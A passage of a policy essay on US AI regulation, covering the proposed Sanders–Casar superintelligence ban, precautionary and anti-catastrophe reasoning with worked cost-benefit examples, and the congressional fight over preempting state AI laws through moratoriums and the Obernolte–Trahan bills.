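| Permanent ban | Never build superintelligent AI | Sanders and Casar (2026) | No proof of safety would be enough |

Kokotajlo made two recommendations. The first was far more openness. He said METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. The second was for OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10 percent. That would slow the companies down considerably, but they could still sell their existing models.

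The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

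The bill's definition of superintelligence may be its biggest problem. The term usually means systems far better than humans, but the bill's summary also covers systems that only match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A ban worded like the summary could arguably apply to a product already on sale.

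Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attack the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They predict it would damage innovation, competition, economic growth, national security and free speech, and they object to its prison terms and to the new department's control over the technology. They also say the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals to give the public a share of AI companies' profits, because restricting the industry would leave less profit to share.

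The contradiction is not serious, since someone can want to ban the most dangerous systems and tax the rest. Their objection that the pause is "indeterminate" is much stronger. The pause would last until the agency had finished its rules, and the summary gives no deadline. An understaffed agency, or one whose leaders disliked AI, could extend the pause by working slowly. A cautious drug regulator causes the same problem when it delays a drug, but this delay would hold up a whole industry.

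### Who calls it precaution

None of the witnesses who wanted more rules seems to have used the term "precautionary principle". It does not appear in Kak's opening statement, Richards's written testimony or Kokotajlo's statement. But at the May 2025 hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who opposed new rules, said that Europe takes "a precautionary approach", according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. He meant that Europe often regulates before there is a well-documented need.

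That description doesn't fit Kak very well, because she was asking for rules against harms for which there was already evidence. Her argument could therefore meet Thierer's demand for a compelling case, at least if a wrongly withheld benefit counts as serious harm. Disclosure and testing are precautionary only when lawmakers require them before evidence of harm is available, and even then only in the weak sense of the Rio Declaration.

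Licensing and the pause are precautionary in the strong sense, because developers would have to show that their models were safe. So is a statement signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. The Sanders–Casar ban is stricter than the strong precautionary principle because it is permanent, so it denies innovators the chance to prove safety that the principle gives them.

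### When a delay is worth its cost

An invented example shows why people who accept the same principle can still disagree about a particular model. Suppose that testing a model delays its release by six months, so society loses 6 units of benefit, and that testing halves the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of an accident is greater than 12 divided by that harm.

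If the accident would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 1.2 percent. If it would do 20 units, the probability must exceed 60 percent. These thresholds also depend heavily on how good the tests are. If the tests prevented only a tenth of the expected harm, the threshold for the large accident would rise to 6 percent, and the delay would never be worthwhile for the small one. Kokotajlo's doubts about testing therefore weaken the case for a delay whose only purpose is to run tests.

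The 60 percent threshold is compatible with testing everyday systems. Staff in Michigan could probably have found the system's errors by checking a few hundred cases by hand, which would have cost far less than a six-month delay. Regulators can often estimate such harms from records, and when they can, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

Comparing expected costs and benefits is not enough when nobody knows the probability of harm. If estimates for the 1,000-unit accident run from 0.1 to 10 percent, the expected benefit of testing runs from 0.5 to 50 units, which is too wide a range to settle whether to wait. Strong precaution would have regulators wait for proof of safety whatever the estimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that this gives them no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids both the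 product and the restriction. In his view, people miss this because they notice only the more vivid of the two dangers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is an example of a restriction that carries its own risk, since it withdrew a tool for cyber defence to prevent cyberattacks.

Sunstein kept a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes, which he called the "anti-catastrophe principle". Thierer also prefers that name. Under it, when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, officials should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should still consider the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates.

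In the invented example, the worst outcome without a delay is a loss of 1,000. If testing would make the accident half as bad, the worst outcome with a delay is a loss of 506, so the rule favours waiting. But if testing would only make the accident half as likely, the full accident could still happen, and the worst outcome with a delay is a loss of 1,006, so the rule favours immediate release. This result is odd, but it may help explain why people who fear the worst often ask for a pause or a ban.

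Irreversible harm gives a further reason to wait, even when the probability is known. A company can withdraw a model that does reversible harm and learn from the mistake, but nobody can undo the loss of human control. Because a delay can end at any time, waiting keeps both options open. This has value in itself, so the threshold should be lower than 1.2 percent. How much lower depends on what people expect to learn during the delay and on whether the delay itself does permanent harm, as it would to a patient who died waiting for a treatment.

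China makes Sunstein's version harder to apply. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the September 2026 hearing that if the United States paused, China would not. If she is right, a pause might only let a less careful developer reach dangerous AI first. Pausing and continuing could then both end in catastrophe, and the choice would again depend on unknown probabilities. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted her claim. Liu reports that he asked why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its own economy.

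## The learning period and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2024 Thierer proposed a learning period, a limited time in which Congress would block most new AI rules so that companies could experiment while lawmakers learned which problems needed a law. Under the plan in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, Congress would bar any new general-purpose AI regulator, any new licensing scheme and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market.

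Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply. States would keep some authority in fields they traditionally run, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Federal agencies would have to review how their current rules affect AI. Governments could also "fill gaps as necessary", which leaves the proposal's limits unclear. A state that required bias audits of hiring software might say it was filling a gap in discrimination law, while Thierer would probably call the requirement a new mandate.

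The proposal set no length for the learning period. Thierer (2025) developed the idea for the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, but still gave no length. He wrote that the moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He also asked Congress to consider having it cover laws on AI discrimination, such as Colorado's.

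In those comments the learning period was his second choice. He preferred full preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium also preempts state law, but only temporarily, whereas full preemption has no end date and usually comes with federal rules to replace the state ones.

A regulatory sandbox is narrower than a learning period. In a sandbox, a regulator waives particular existing rules for a company that applies, then monitors the trial. A learning period leaves existing rules in place and bars new ones for everybody. It is nearly the reverse of a development pause, because it halts new rules while developers continue their work.

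### The two precedents

Thierer cited two federal laws as models. One, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, barred states from taxing internet access, taxing the same online sale twice, or taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. This moratorium originally ran for three years. The Act let states keep some access taxes they already had and set up a commission to study internet taxation. States could still pass other laws about the internet during the moratorium, as California did with its data breach law in 2002.

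So the 1998 law is a good precedent for a temporary federal limit on the states, but a poor one for a general ban on state regulation.

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 restrained a federal regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the states. For eight years the FAA could not issue most rules to protect the people aboard a commercial spacecraft. It could still act against a design or practice that had caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss, and it still protected people on the ground. Operators needed a licence or an experimental permit to launch, and they had to inform passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent.

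An AI law on that model would let people take risks they understood, require permission for activities that endangered bystanders, and allow new rules after an accident. Thierer wanted much less regulation than that. He could fairly answer that launch licensing already existed in 2004, and that his plan would bar only new licences. But AI has no existing licences, so barring new ones would leave bystanders with less protection.

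Both periods have also lasted much longer than Congress first planned. Congress kept extending the tax moratorium and made it permanent in 2016, and the limit on the FAA now runs until 2028. Lawmakers may have extended the limits because they learned that they worked, or because the industries that benefited lobbied to keep them. In either case, a learning period's scheduled end date is weak evidence of how long it will last.

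### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. Under the version the House passed, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained the moratorium's exceptions. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, as well as general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. A job applicant could therefore still sue under a state age-discrimination law if a hiring program marked down older people, but the state could not require the program's developer to test it for bias first.

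The boundary was not always clear. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, including those based on ordinary statistics, so a court might well have found that such a law violated it.

The moratorium also differed from Thierer's learning period. It restrained only the states, whereas his proposal would have limited new federal rules too. The moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws, while his April comments had mostly described a limit on new ones.

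The committee approved the moratorium on 14 May, a week before the hearing at which Thierer and Kak testified. According to Hendrix's transcript, Kak said in her opening statement that with so few federal laws in place, a moratorium would "set the clock back" and "freeze it there". Thierer said it would give innovators "breathing space" and that states could still pass technology-neutral rules. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, objected that the committee had blocked state laws before it had a federal framework to replace them.

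Frazier and Thierer answered Castor's objection by pointing out that Congress has often displaced state law, including in aviation, banking and medical devices. But federal agencies regulate safety in aviation and medical devices, so those examples support national rules better than they support a period without them. The tax moratorium is a closer precedent, though it covered much less.

One disagreement was over whether a moratorium would make Congress act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said nobody wanted it to last ten years and that he would like to see "months, not years". He thought it would push everyone to negotiate a federal law. The reasoning, according to an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, is that members can now point to state activity as proof that the system works, and without that excuse they would face more pressure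 to legislate.

Lori Trahan said the moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay. She agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but said House leaders had dropped the committee's privacy bill when large technology companies lobbied against it.

Trahan had the better argument. Companies that dislike differing state laws have a reason to accept a federal one, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws would have removed most of that reason as soon as it took effect. Obernolte's version might have worked with a six-month ban, but the bill did not include one.

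The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium was a small part of a very large bill, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support it had. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said, much as Castor had, that Congress should not block state protections until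 it had passed its own.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

### How bad the patchwork is

The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the claim that differing state laws would overwhelm AI companies. In his April comments, Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But most bills never become law, and Kak told the May hearing that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes. Many of those would hardly affect a company that makes hiring software.

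Thierer's point about definitions is stronger. State bills on AI discrimination use terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" but define them differently. A small company that sells one product in twenty states might have to check each state's definitions to find out whether the law covers it, even if the laws have much the same aim.

Colorado is his main example. Its 2024 law requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. Users must also assess the system's effects and tell people when the system helps make a decision about them. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law but warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime". He asked Congress for a national approach, and a year later endorsed the federal moratorium.

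In August 2025 Colorado's legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, giving itself another session to rewrite the requirements. Thierer treats the delay as proof that the law was too costly and confusing. The delay is evidence of that, but it also shows that a state reconsidered a rule before it took effect, without help from Congress.

California's experience fits the patchwork argument less easily. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers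 to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism.

New York and Illinois then passed their own frontier AI laws. Frazier and Thierer had warned in 2025 that bills in those two states would burden developers with "bespoke" reporting requirements. But Bullock (2026) finds in *Congress Should Do Something* that the three states' transparency rules are "substantially identical". Illinois also requires audits, but a developer could probably write one safety document for all three states.

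By September 2025 Thierer was also arguing that one or two large states could impose their rules on the whole country, because companies would follow the strictest. He made this argument to a House Judiciary subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025). He may be right, but companies would then face something close to a single rule. The remaining objection is that California wrote it, which supports passing a federal law more than it supports having no law at all.

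### After the moratorium failed

At the September hearing, Thierer said Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. For the second option, he distinguished between developing AI and using it. The federal government would regulate frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates them. States could not require audits meant to prevent discrimination, but they could still punish harmful uses afterwards under general laws.

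Republican leaders tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the plan in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

President Trump then signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order criticised Colorado's law by name and called for a draft federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety.

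The order differed from a learning period because it had no end date and left every state law in force until a court ruled otherwise. It may even have added to the uncertainty that opponents of a patchwork of state laws complain about. A company in Colorado now had to consider both the state's requirements and the chance that a federal lawsuit would overturn them.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

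Obernolte and Trahan, who had taken opposite sides on the moratorium in May 2025, released a joint draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, it would put federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Those developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have to report safety incidents and submit to independent audits, but they would not need permission to release a model.

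The draft would therefore replace state rules with federal ones, and only its three-year limit closely resembles a learning period. It is also more likely to produce learning than a moratorium alone. Thierer had written in 2024 that a moratorium would let policymakers gain knowledge by "testing predictions and policies", but states cannot test policies they are barred from adopting. Under the draft, Congress would at least learn from incident reports and audits what had gone wrong before the three years ended.

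California's SB 53 had already provided such a lesson. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with the law by publishing a cursory description of its safety practices. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. The case for letting states experiment is strong here, though companies across the country bear part of the cost of each experiment.

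People disagree about how much state law the draft would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, and would preempt California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could preempt the frontier laws. Bullock thinks a court would probably go further, because no earlier statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and judges would have no precedent for it. He would welcome replacing state frontier rules with equivalent federal ones, but thinks the draft as written is harmful overall. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

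The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

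The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard. For now, no federal statute broadly bars states from regulating AI.

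### Whether the witnesses changed anything

Thierer probably started the discussion of a moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with first suggesting the learning period. He proposed it to the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 and to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. The House committee approved a moratorium less than six weeks later.

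The timing suggests influence but does not prove it. Venture capital firms and Polis also wanted preemption, and Obernolte had his own reasons to favour federal rules. The House text also left out Thierer's limits on federal regulation. The committee approved the provision the week before Thierer testified on 21 May, so his testimony cannot have produced it, though it may have helped to defend it. Better evidence would be an early draft that used his wording, or a committee member's account of where the idea came from.

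The evidence that Kak defeated the moratorium is even weaker. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against it, and the senator whose change of mind mattered most was a Republican concerned about children and musicians. Kak had also raised the danger to children, but so had many others.

Thierer's September 2025 testimony looks more like the 2026 draft, which also separates development from use and gives CAISI a larger role. But other people had made similar proposals, and DLA Piper traces the section establishing CAISI in law to an older bipartisan bill.

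California's SB 53 was the clearest influence on the draft. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions repeat the law almost word for word. California could not have enforced SB 53 if the 2025 moratorium had passed in the form the House approved.
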